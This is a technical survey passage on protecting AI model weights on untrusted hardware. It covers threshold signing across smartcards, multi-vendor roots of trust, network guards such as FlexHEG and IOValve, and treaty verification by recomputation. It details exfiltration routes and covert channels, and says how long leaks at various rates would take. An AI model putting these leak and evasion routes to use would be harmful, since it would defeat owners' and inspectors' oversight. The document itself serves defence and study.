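Myst uses Schnorr signatures, which, like ECDSA signatures, need a fresh secret number for each signature. A host computer passes requests to the chips and assembles their answers.

1. Ahead of time, each chip generates a secret number *r* and gives the host the point *r* · G. If the numbers are 11, 52 and 90, the host adds the points and gets R = 153 · G = 52 · G. It stores R under an index number.
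2. To sign a document, the host sends all three chips the document's hash, R and the index.
3. Each chip checks that the host is on its list of authorised users and that the index is new. It then hashes R, the document's hash and the index together to get a number *e*. Suppose *e* is 7.
4. Each chip calculates *r* − *e* · *x* from its own *r* and its own share *x*. A gets 11 − 7 · 20, which wraps around to 73. B gets 40 and C gets 4.
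5. The host adds the three results. They come to 117, which wraps around to 16, so the signature is the pair (16, 7).

A single chip with the private key 34 and the secret number 52 would have produced the same signature, because 52 − 7 · 34 also wraps around to 16. Anyone can check the signature by calculating 16 · G + 7 · Y, which equals R, and repeating the hash. The checker needs only one public key and cannot tell that three chips were involved.

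The chips reject an old index because a chip that used the same *r* twice would reveal its share. If A signed again with *r* = 11 and *e* = 9, it would return 33. The two answers differ by 40 and the two values of *e* by 2, so A's share must be 20.

Decryption works similarly. A sender encodes a message as a point *m*, picks a random number *k*, and sends C₁ = *k* · G and C₂ = *m* + *k* · Y. Each chip multiplies C₁ by its share. The host subtracts the three results from C₂, which leaves *m*. The message could be the key to a model's encrypted weights, but the host ends up with it, so the host must be allowed to have it.

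### How many chips may be malicious

In this scheme, the private key stays secret even if all but one of the chips in a quorum are malicious and cooperating. It also stays secret if every chip is malicious, provided the chips belong to attackers who don't share what they know. If each chip has an independent probability *p* of being compromised, the probability that all *k* chips in a quorum are compromised is *pᵏ*. For example, if *p* is 1 in 1,000, the probability for three chips is 1 in a billion.

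If a quorum requires every chip to take part, a single chip can disable it by not responding. Other schemes let a smaller number of chips sign, but they provide somewhat less secrecy.

| Arrangement | Malicious chips before the key leaks | Chips that can stop without halting the service |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | none | none |
| Three chips, all needed | two | none |
| Three chips, any two needed | one | one |

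Mavroudis and colleagues chose the second arrangement, because a chip that refuses to work is easier to notice and replace than one that leaks. To cope with chips that wear out, they let several quorums hold the same key. Each chip in the old quorum splits its share into random pieces and sends one piece to each chip in the new quorum, which adds up the pieces it receives. Copying the shares across would be dangerous, because if A were malicious in the old quorum and B's and C's counterparts were malicious in the new one, the three together would have the whole key. Extra quorums don't help against a supplier that wants to shut the service down, since its chips would be in every quorum.

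Myst still depends on its operator to choose chips from suppliers that are really independent, and on its developers to write sound software. An intruder who takes over an authorised host can't extract the key but can have the chips sign anything.

### What the prototype cost in speed

The prototype is a circuit board with 120 smartcard chips, arranged in 40 quorums of three from different manufacturers. A programmable chip, also untrusted, routes messages between them.

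| | Result |
|---|---|
| Time for one decryption | 119 milliseconds |
| Time for one signature | about 517 milliseconds |
| Decryptions per second, all 40 quorums | 315 |
| Signatures per second, all 40 quorums | 77 |
| Extra time to decrypt or sign, compared with one chip | under 1% |
| Extra time to generate a key with three chips | 303 milliseconds |

Signing and decrypting take hardly any longer with three chips than with one because the chips work at the same time. The main drawback is the extra hardware, since the same 120 chips could handle roughly three times as many requests if each worked alone. The signing time excludes the 169 milliseconds for step 1, which the researchers ran in advance.

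Dufka, Sedlacek and Svenda (2022) report in *SHINE* that storing points in advance exposes Myst to an attack published in 2019. (Svenda is also one of Myst's designers.) An attacker who keeps many signing sessions open at once can choose the inputs so that the honest chip's answers combine into a valid signature on a document it never signed. Myst's original security proof had assumed a constant number of signing requests. The protocol is safe if the chips finish each signature before preparing the next. Adding a round of hashes, like the one in key generation, also stops the attack. The SHINE protocol keeps the advance preparation in a form that resists the attack, and its designers ran it on five smartcard models.

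Adapting the method to existing roots of trust would take more work, because Caliptra and many others sign with ECDSA. With Schnorr signatures, each chip multiplies its share of the key by a public number, and the chips add their results together. ECDSA divides by a secret number, so the chips cannot simply add their partial results and need a more elaborate protocol. *Two-Party ECDSA with JavaCard-Based Smartcards* describes splitting an ECDSA key between a phone and a card, and names the card's limited computing power as a significant obstacle.

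### Why it suits a root of trust but not an accelerator

A root of trust signs a few reports when a machine starts, signs more when somebody sends a challenge, and may occasionally release a key. One Myst quorum can produce nearly 7,000 signatures an hour using slow chips from 2017 or earlier, which is far more than a single machine should need.

An accelerator's work is much harder to divide among chips than signing, because the weights and prompts it multiplies are both secret. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *TeeDAO* that computers holding shares of secret values can add them without communicating, but have to exchange messages to multiply them. If half of the 4,614 trillion operations a second on Google's Ironwood TPU were multiplications and each caused only one byte of traffic, the chips would have to exchange about 2,300 terabytes a second, more than 300 times Ironwood's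 memory bandwidth. Processing whole matrices at once would greatly reduce this traffic, but the shares are much longer than the low-precision numbers that accelerators handle quickly, and other steps in a neural network would need more messages.

Running the same calculation on three accelerators and comparing the answers is much simpler than Myst's approach. The Boeing 777's flight computers take a majority vote among three processors for this reason. Mavroudis and colleagues point out that such copying does not protect secrets. Each accelerator would hold all the model's weights, so a leak from any one accelerator could expose all of them.

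### Splitting secrets between vendors' servers

The closest large-scale relative of Myst is SVR3, which lets users of the messaging app Signal recover a key with a PIN if they lose their phones. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it divides each user's secret among Intel's SGX on Microsoft's cloud, AMD's SEV-SNP on Google's, and Amazon's Nitro on Amazon's. An attacker who breaks any two still can't recover the secret. The servers cost a quarter of a cent per user per year, and a recovery takes 365 milliseconds. All three have to be working for a recovery, but most users would notice nothing if one failed, since their phones still have the secret and can back it up again. Signal had rolled out part of the system to millions of users when the paper appeared.

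TeeDAO refreshes the shares to guard against a thief who has time to break the three systems one after another. In the three-chip example, the chips could add 30, −50 and 20 to their shares of 20, 45 and 70. These changes cancel out, so the new shares of 50, 96 and 90 still add up to 34 after wrapping around. A thief who had A's old share and stole the other two after the refresh would get 4 instead of 34. TeeDAO's servers also vote to expel a machine when its maker revokes it.

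Xu and colleagues assume that each type of TEE needs a different attack. That is doubtful for their own prototype, which uses Intel's SGX, Intel's TDX and a TEE from the Chinese processor maker Hygon. *TEE.fail* showed that one stolen Intel key can sign reports for both SGX and TDX. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) also attributes the recent interposer attacks largely to deterministic memory encryption, which current TEEs from different makers share. Expelling revoked machines would also not remove a machine with an undiscovered trojan, because its maker would have no reason to revoke it.

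### Requiring two roots of trust to agree

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes an Intel service that can verify reports from a TDX virtual machine and its Nvidia GPU together. The two reports cover different components, so a verifier could not use either one to detect that the other was false.

Data Center Execution Assurance, a TPM-based design, requires two roots of trust to attest to the same virtual machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Intel's TDX, so a thief with a stolen Intel key would also need a TPM that the cloud provider had certified. The design doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which records measurements only at launch.

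Sakurai objects that a TPM has its own weaknesses and takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds to sign each report. A customer who checks once before sending a key would hardly notice the delay. The security objection is weaker, because the verifier still requires the Intel report. Rezabek and colleagues point out that an attacker who broke only the TPM would be no better off than against TDX alone. Sakurai's alternative resembles Intel's ownership endorsements, but also works with AMD and Arm and takes only milliseconds. It leaves the processor maker as the only root of trust for the software, and Sakurai excludes hardware compromised in the supply chain.

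Apple adopted a two-vendor rule in 2026, when it extended Private Cloud Compute, the service that runs its AI requests, to Google's data centres. The system combines Nvidia's confidential computing, Intel's TDX and Google's Titan, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports that, for software attestation, any component that could leak user data relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple also keeps a cryptographically verifiable, append-only record of the hardware in the fleet. If attestation requires both Intel's and Google's roots of trust, a stolen Intel key is not enough to impersonate a server. The rule covers software but not the GPU's circuits.

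### Shared suppliers and false measurements

The 1-in-a-billion figure for three chips holds only if they are compromised independently. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that one attacker has compromised all three, perhaps because the same foundry made them. The chance that the whole quorum is compromised is then at least 1 in 10,000, and adding a fourth chip from that foundry would not lower that minimum. Several smartcard makers own factories, but others use contract foundries, so a buyer has to find out where each die was made.

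Many chips can also share an honest mistake. An abstract in the research archive CPS-VO describes a flaw in how chips generated RSA keys, which affected at least tens of millions of devices. Myst's protocols would survive such a flaw in one supplier's chips, but a bug in the Myst program would affect every quorum because all the smartcards run it. Dufka and colleagues suggest running different signing protocols on different chips, and built a translator that lets some of them produce a signature together.

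Even three independent, uncompromised chips cannot verify a measurement if they all receive it from the accelerator. If the accelerator sends a false hash, A, B and C will sign it together, just as Caliptra would in passive mode. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) describes how to protect the wires between a processor and its TPM, but that does not help if the processor calculated the wrong hash. Instead, each chip could read the accelerator's boot flash directly, as Titan does, and the chips could release a key only if all of them found the right firmware.

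## Putting the trusted hardware outside the accelerator

Roots of trust can verify that an accelerator received the right firmware, but even several of them together cannot examine its circuits. The owner can instead treat the accelerator as hostile and control its connections. A trojan that has copied a model's weights still has to send them out. If all the accelerator's traffic passes through a separate device, or guard, the owner can block that transfer without knowing that the trojan exists. The CPU's memory controls already confine a GPU within one machine, and a guard extends that confinement to the network.

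*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares ways for states to check how other states use AI chips. It counts untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with security features built into the chips. Engineers could instead attach separate monitoring devices to insecure chips already in service, and design those devices for security rather than speed. But Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around either kind of hardware until researchers solve a list of open problems, and many of the devices do not exist yet.

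### How long a leak would take

Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and a guard limits outgoing traffic to 1 megabit a second. A thief who had the whole allowance would need:

8 × 10¹² bits / 10⁶ bits per second = 8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 93 days

If the guard blocked the network completely, the thief might still have a covert channel, a signal path not designed for communication. A trojan could, for example, vary the chip's power consumption for someone outside the building to measure. At 10 bits a second, copying the same weights would take about 25,000 years.

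| Outgoing rate | 1 TB of weights | A 2,000-character prompt | A 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 gigabytes a second (PCIe 5.0) | 16 seconds | under a microsecond | under a microsecond |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 16 milliseconds | 0.3 milliseconds |
| 1 kilobit a second | 250 years | 16 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 10 bits a second | 25,000 years | 27 minutes | 26 seconds |

A limit on traffic protects model weights because they are large, but it does almost nothing to protect a customer's prompt or a cryptographic key, which is small enough to leak within the limit. An owner who suspects the accelerator should therefore keep long-lived keys out of it.

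A text service could work within the 1-megabit-per-second limit. At about four characters per token (the word fragments that a language model writes), the limit allows about 30,000 tokens a second. Images or video would need far more bandwidth.

If 100 machines hold the same weights and each has its own allowance, each could send a different hundredth, and the thief would have everything in about 22 hours instead of 93 days. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole site. A thief might also accept a less precise copy, because rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits cuts the 93 days to about 23. But a thief who hid the weights in 1% of the permitted traffic to avoid notice would need 25 years for the full copy.

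### FlexHEG: a guard and an accelerator in one sealed box

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes FlexHEG, a system that puts a guard beside the accelerator and encloses both. FlexHEG is meant to let an AI developer prove to a regulator or a rival state that it has followed a rule, such as a cap on the computation used in training, without revealing its model. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

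The trusted parts are an open-source guarantee processor and an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. The guarantee processor checks the accelerator's work against the rules and signs certificates. In the strongest version, it also controls an interlock, a link controller on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator, so engineers can treat the accelerator as a black box.

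Petrie and Aarne give a procedure for connecting many accelerators into a cluster. In outline:

1. The operator declares which accelerators will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its accelerator's permitted recipients. In a stricter version, it has to ask an outside authority for the keys and for permission.
3. It generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption circuit on the outgoing link.
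4. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
5. The recipients' guarantee processors decrypt the session key and load it into the circuits on their incoming links.

The accelerator never handles these keys. If it tried to send data elsewhere, only the declared recipients could decrypt it. One weakness is that each sender uses a single key for all its recipients, so an intruder who broke into one guard could read the traffic of every accelerator that sends to it and forge messages from those accelerators. Petrie and Aarne suggest that guards also periodically sign a running record of their messages, which would expose the forgeries.

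Nobody has measured the overhead. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AES-GCM encryption takes about 75 simple operations per byte, and compare that with the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations an H100 can perform each second. For the 900 gigabytes a second that an H100 can exchange over NVLink:

900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4%

Encrypting PCIe traffic would take roughly 0.5% of the chip's computing power by the same method, and encrypting all traffic to the GPU's memory roughly 11%. Dedicated circuits would probably be more efficient.

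The enclosure is harder to design. A fine conducting mesh in its walls can detect drilling, because damage changes the mesh's electrical properties, and a battery keeps the sensors working if the power is cut. For inspections, it may be enough that tampering leaves a visible trace. If the rules must hold even against an owner who openly breaks them, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before the owner can reach it. The options include discharging capacitors into the chip, permanently changing thousands of one-time switches inside it, and igniting a reactive material on its surface.

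The box must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and it makes repairs harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones. An enclosure that nobody may open would need spare accelerators inside. Petrie and Aarne know of four commercial devices with the top rating for tamper protection, and of no public attack on any of them, but they think a state could probably break the best enclosures now available.

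They mention only one prototype, which monitors an accelerator's power consumption. The rest is a research plan with a budget of $10 million to $100 million. They hoped for deployment by 2027, but estimated that it would take two to four years even if adding the parts to existing machines was straightforward.

### When the adversary is the accelerator's maker

FlexHEG's main adversary is the accelerator's owner, either a company that wants to cheat a regulator or a state that wants to break a treaty. In one of its four scenarios, outsiders or dishonest staff try to steal model weights. Petrie and Aarne also worry that a state could plant a weakness in FlexHEG's own parts. None of the scenarios includes an accelerator maker that wants its customers' data, a threat that would change how several design choices should be judged.

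The best place for the guard depends on who is suspected. Petrie and Aarne find that a guarantee processor on the accelerator's own die gives the best security against a dishonest owner, who would have difficulty altering signals inside a chip. But a dishonest maker or foundry could alter both the accelerator and the processor, as with Caliptra, so the buyer would want a separate guard from another supplier. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for outside developers to add one, and a buyer can sometimes choose who makes the card. Amazon put its own network cards in its racks of Nvidia GPUs.

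A guard in the network card cannot observe the NVLink traffic between accelerators in a rack. A trojan in one GPU could pass data to a trojan in another, but the data would still have to go through a guarded card to leave the rack. The owner should therefore treat the whole rack as hostile and guard every exit from it.

Putting the guard outside the accelerator also makes some of its evidence less reliable. The guard can observe network traffic and power consumption itself, but it would get memory contents and performance counters from the accelerator, which could falsify them. This affects the proposed method for enforcing a cap on training. Each guard would log how many operations each accelerator had contributed and send the log along with the data, so that the next guard could add new sources without counting any twice. The log would take only about 30 megabytes for a million sources.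 If the operation counts came from a malicious accelerator's own counters, the log would be wrong, though power readings would give a partial check.

It would be better for the guarantee processor to recompute some of the accelerator's work. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match the speed of one of the 192 arithmetic units in a Blackwell GPU, which would let it repeat about 0.5% of the GPU's calculations. It would need reliable copies of the inputs, so recomputation works best for data that the processor has seen pass over the link.

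The enclosure would not protect against a circuit already in the chip when the box was closed, but it would stop an accomplice in the data centre from wiring a second connection around the guard. Capacitors on the circuit board could disable the accelerator without relying on it to carry out a command, whereas switches built into its die would have to come from the suspect maker.

The maker of the guarantee processor may also be dishonest. To address this, Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips, or using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers that act only when at least two agree. They also suggest FPGAs, chips whose logic the user configures after manufacture, because a foundry would not know in advance which part of the chip would do what.

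### IOValve: sandbox rules on a separate network device

*IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) presents a working guard for companies that process confidential data on rented machines. The design treats the software that handles the data, including the operating system, GPU drivers and machine-learning libraries, as untrusted because it is too large to audit. The guard lets all of this software run freely and controls only what the machine sends.

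The guard is a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. The prototype uses Nvidia's BlueField-3, which has 16 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. The DPU is the machine's only network device and is configured to ignore administrative commands from the machine. It also controls the machine's management controller, so it can restart the machine and install a fresh system.

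Before the customer sends any data, the DPU uses SPDM attestation to prove what software it is running. It then receives the encryption keys and a list of permitted partners, which are the customer's other rented machines and the customer's own site. It blocks everything except encrypted traffic with those partners. If the GPU tried to send out all the weights, they would reach only computers that the customer controls. Because the DPU restricts the recipients this way, it does not need a low traffic limit.

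Encryption hides the content of traffic but not its timing or size, and malicious software could use either as a covert channel. IOValve addresses this problem.

1. Software on the machine puts an outgoing message in a buffer in the machine's memory.
2. The DPU copies the message into its own memory, which the machine cannot access.
3. At fixed intervals, the DPU sends an encrypted block of fixed size, normally 256 kilobytes. It pads short messages, and sends a dummy block if it has no message.
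4. The receiving DPU discards the dummies and passes real messages to its own machine.

Someone watching the cable sees an unchanging stream of random-looking data.

The copy in step 2 prevents a subtler leak. An ordinary network card reads directly from the machine's memory, so a program can slow the card down by flooding that memory with requests. A spy outside could read slow packets as ones and fast packets as zeros. Lee and colleagues tested this with small transfers between two machines. Flooding the memory raised the average time from 6.06 to 8.75 microseconds with the ordinary arrangement, and from 7.04 to 7.09 microseconds when the card read from the DPU's memory.

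They also used a statistic that is 0 if two sets of timings have the same distribution and 1 if the sets do not overlap. It was 1 for the ordinary arrangement and 0.069 for IOValve's. Flooding the PCIe connection gave similar results. These tests do not measure a leak rate in bits per second, so they don't show where IOValve would fall in the table of rates.

| Test | Cost of IOValve |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters | 2.1% to 4.1% more time |
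| Running the 8-billion-parameter model on batches of prompts | 1.4% lower peak throughput |
| Training and fine-tuning a model of molecular motion | 3.4% and 5.1% more time |
| Network throughput alone, for transfers above 30 megabytes | 18.7% to 39.1% lower |
| Network delay alone | at least 77% higher |

The applications lose much less than the raw network does because they spend most of their time computing. The prototype had only two machines, each with one Tesla P40, a GPU from 2016, joined by a 100-gigabit cable. Current GPUs compute much faster, so the network would probably account for more of the total time, although larger models would reduce its share. IOValve also suits chatbots poorly because prompts and answers vary in length, and hiding that variation would take very large blocks filled mostly with padding.

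Lee and colleagues trust the cloud provider's hardware and its physical security. They reason that a large provider would ruin itself by spying on customers, that few employees can enter a data centre, and that a remote hacker cannot touch the machines. These arguments do not cover a dishonest chip maker. Still, much of the protection also applies to a malicious GPU, because IOValve is designed to work even if everything running on the machine is hostile. A GPU that took over the operating system could send only what hostile software could already send over the network.

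However, the researchers ran their flooding test only from the CPU, and a GPU can also send requests over PCIe, which connects the DPU to the machine. IOValve does not protect the correctness of results, so a malicious GPU could return wrong answers. Nvidia makes the BlueField, so a customer who suspects Nvidia's supply chain would need another company's DPU. Amazon, AMD, Intel and Microsoft have comparable devices, but IOValve's code uses Nvidia's libraries and would need some rewriting to run on them.

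### Recording the traffic and recomputing samples

FlexHEG and IOValve both need one guard that everybody relies on. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to do without one when verifying a treaty between rival states. The data centre's owner may secretly break the rules, and the foreign inspector may try to steal the owner's models. Neither has to trust any chip that the other supplies.

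Cankaya thinks nobody could make a complex chip that both sides would trust, partly because of dopant trojans and partly because three decades of nuclear arms control research have produced only extremely simple circuits that both parties accept. Cankaya therefore proposes spreading the work over separate devices that check one another.

1. A splitter copies the traffic between a group of accelerators and the outside world. A network tap, a simple device with no changeable program, hashes the copy.
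2. The tap sends only the hashes to the inspector. The owner receives an identical copy, recomputes the hashes, and so knows that the tap has sent nothing else.
3. The owner stores the original traffic, or keeps what is needed to reproduce it.
4. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The owner has to put the matching traffic into an isolated room inside the data centre.
5. At least three computer systems in the room recompute the work separately. The owner trusts one, the inspector another, and a third party the last. Each comes from a different supply chain.
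6. If the systems agree, a short verdict leaves the room. A disagreement starts an investigation.

Both sides need to trust only optical parts that contain no logic. The simplest splitter is two fibres with their glass cores fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope. Data diodes, which let signals through in one direction only, carry the inspector's requests into the room. For outgoing messages, the owner's equipment converts the light to an electrical signal and back, which removes anything hidden in the light itself. Sending the messages in batches hides their timing. A splitter then returns a copy to the inspector's device, which confirms that the owner has not changed the message.

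The isolated room may need fast accelerators, but no one has to trust those either. A small trusted device gives an accelerator the inputs without the owner's claimed answer, so the accelerator cannot simply copy it. The device then compares the accelerator's output with the claimed answer.

This precaution is not enough if the accelerators' maker is the adversary. Suppose a trojan in the owner's GPU corrupts the answer to one particular prompt. A GPU of the same model in the isolated room would produce the same corrupted answer, and the comparison would find no difference. The second calculation has to run on a chip that is unlikely to have the same trojan, preferably from another designer and another foundry.

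Different chips normally give slightly different results because they round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. Cankaya proposes recording what determines that order, such as the chip type, the software versions and the number of prompts in each batch, and reproducing the order in software. An emulator has done this for a model with 4 billion parameters, but it is not yet fast.

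The number of samples does not depend on the size of the data centre. If a fraction *p* of the work is false and the inspector checks *n* random samples, the chance of catching at least one false sample is:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 3,000 random checks, an inspector has a 95% chance of detecting a problem that affects one piece of work in 1,000. This deters an owner who cannot risk being caught, and it should also deter a foundry that needs its trojan to stay secret. But a trojan that corrupts one answer in a billion would escape 3,000 checks almost every time. Sampling is better at catching leaks than at catching sabotage, because copying a terabyte of weights takes many messages.

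Recomputation can expose such a leak if the owner can account for every byte that leaves. Neither extra bytes nor an answer worded to encode pieces of the weights would match the recomputed traffic. Cankaya admits that much of a real server's traffic, such as file transfers and management commands, has nothing to do with running models, and asks how far engineers can make it reproducible. The tap also records traffic without blocking it, so the check can only find a leak afterwards, and the owner would need a guard such as IOValve to stop one.

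Cankaya recommends power-line filters and radio jammers against covert channels that bypass the network, and considers it much easier to hold such channels below a kilobit a second than to eliminate them. Leaking 1 terabyte at that rate would take about 250 years. The isolated room needs much stricter shielding because the inspector's own programmable devices handle the owner's secrets there.

Much of the system is still only a design. Stock exchanges and telecoms companies already use network taps, but nobody has built the hard-wired device that would remove hidden signals from the traffic. Nobody has measured the overhead of the whole system. Cankaya expects the system to be politically acceptable if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

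*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the US research institute RAND, applies some of the same ideas to an entire building, with strict partitions, one-way data links and formally verified protocols between the parts. The design aims for Security Level 5, the level in the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. RAND says such a centre could be built now with proven technology, though the centre's fixed software and limited connections would suit only uses such as national security and emergency response.

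### What a guard can enforce

A guard's controls work without any cooperation from the accelerator, but each one leaves something open.

| Control | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of destinations | Sending data to strangers | Hidden messages to a permitted recipient |
| A limit on outgoing traffic | Copying the weights quickly | Leaks of keys and prompts, and slow leaks of weights |
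| Encryption keys held outside the accelerator | Anyone else on the network reading or forging traffic | Reading by recipients who have the keys |
| Cutting the power | Further leaks or sabotage after an alarm | Data that has already left |

The list of permitted destinations protects best during training, when the machines exchange data only with one another. It is weaker for a public chatbot, because the attacker can open an account and become a permitted recipient. The owner would then have to rely on the traffic limit and on recomputing some answers to find hidden messages.

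If the keys stay outside the accelerator and the guard decrypts the weights as it loads them, the accelerator has no key to decrypt the stored copy. Ordinary accelerator memory also loses its contents without power, but a malicious chip could hide a small amount of data in permanent memory. A cautious owner would therefore destroy failed accelerators instead of returning them for repair.

The accelerator needs unencrypted data to do arithmetic, so no guard can hide the data from it. The guard can only limit what the accelerator does with the data afterwards. If a trojan can send data out through a channel that the guard does not cover, encrypting the other channels does not prevent the leak.

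A guard also can't distinguish a correct answer from a plausible wrong one by inspecting traffic alone, so somebody has to repeat the calculation or obtain a proof of it. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a result is correct without revealing the secret inputs. Its validity does not depend on trusting the chip that produced it, so a suspect accelerator could supply both the answer and the proof. However, generating the proof takes a lot of computation. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 GPU to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. That could be practical for a small random sample, but these proofs work with whole numbers and do not yet exactly reproduce the rounding of ordinary accelerators.

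### Attesting the guard

The owner now depends on the guard, and a root of trust such as Titan or Caliptra is much better suited to checking a guard than to checking an accelerator. A guard's behaviour depends largely on its firmware and settings, which attestation covers. If the measurement includes the list of destinations and the traffic limit, a customer's key server can withhold the weights until the guard reports the expected rules.

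A discrete chip like Titan could check the guard's boot flash before the guard starts, while an integrated one like Caliptra would reveal a swapped guard. Petrie and Aarne list OpenTitan and Caliptra among the open designs on which the guarantee processor could be based.

A valid report gives as little assurance against a trojan in the guard's silicon as against one in the accelerator's. But a small guard with a published layout, unlike the accelerator, is practical to examine under a microscope. The BlueField-3 is a poor candidate because it has 16 cores and runs a version of Linux, even though the main parts of IOValve come to only about 2,200 lines of code. Petrie and Aarne prefer to keep the trusted part small. It would control the encryption circuits and read a simple buffer on the data path, while other hardware handled the complexity of fast networking. If that hardware handled only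 encrypted data, a trojan in it could block or delay traffic but not read it.

Attestation does not show where the guard's cables go. A dishonest operator could plug a genuine, correctly configured guard into a machine that also has a second network card. The guard would report the right rules, the customer would send the weights, and the machine would pass them out through the other card. Lee and colleagues assume this does not happen, and in their prototype they left the machines' other network ports unconnected. FlexHEG would seal the guard and the accelerator in one box, and Cankaya would have both sides watch the cabling continuously. A customer who rents a machine remotely can do neither, and has to rely on the provider or an outside inspector to confirm that the guard covers every way out.
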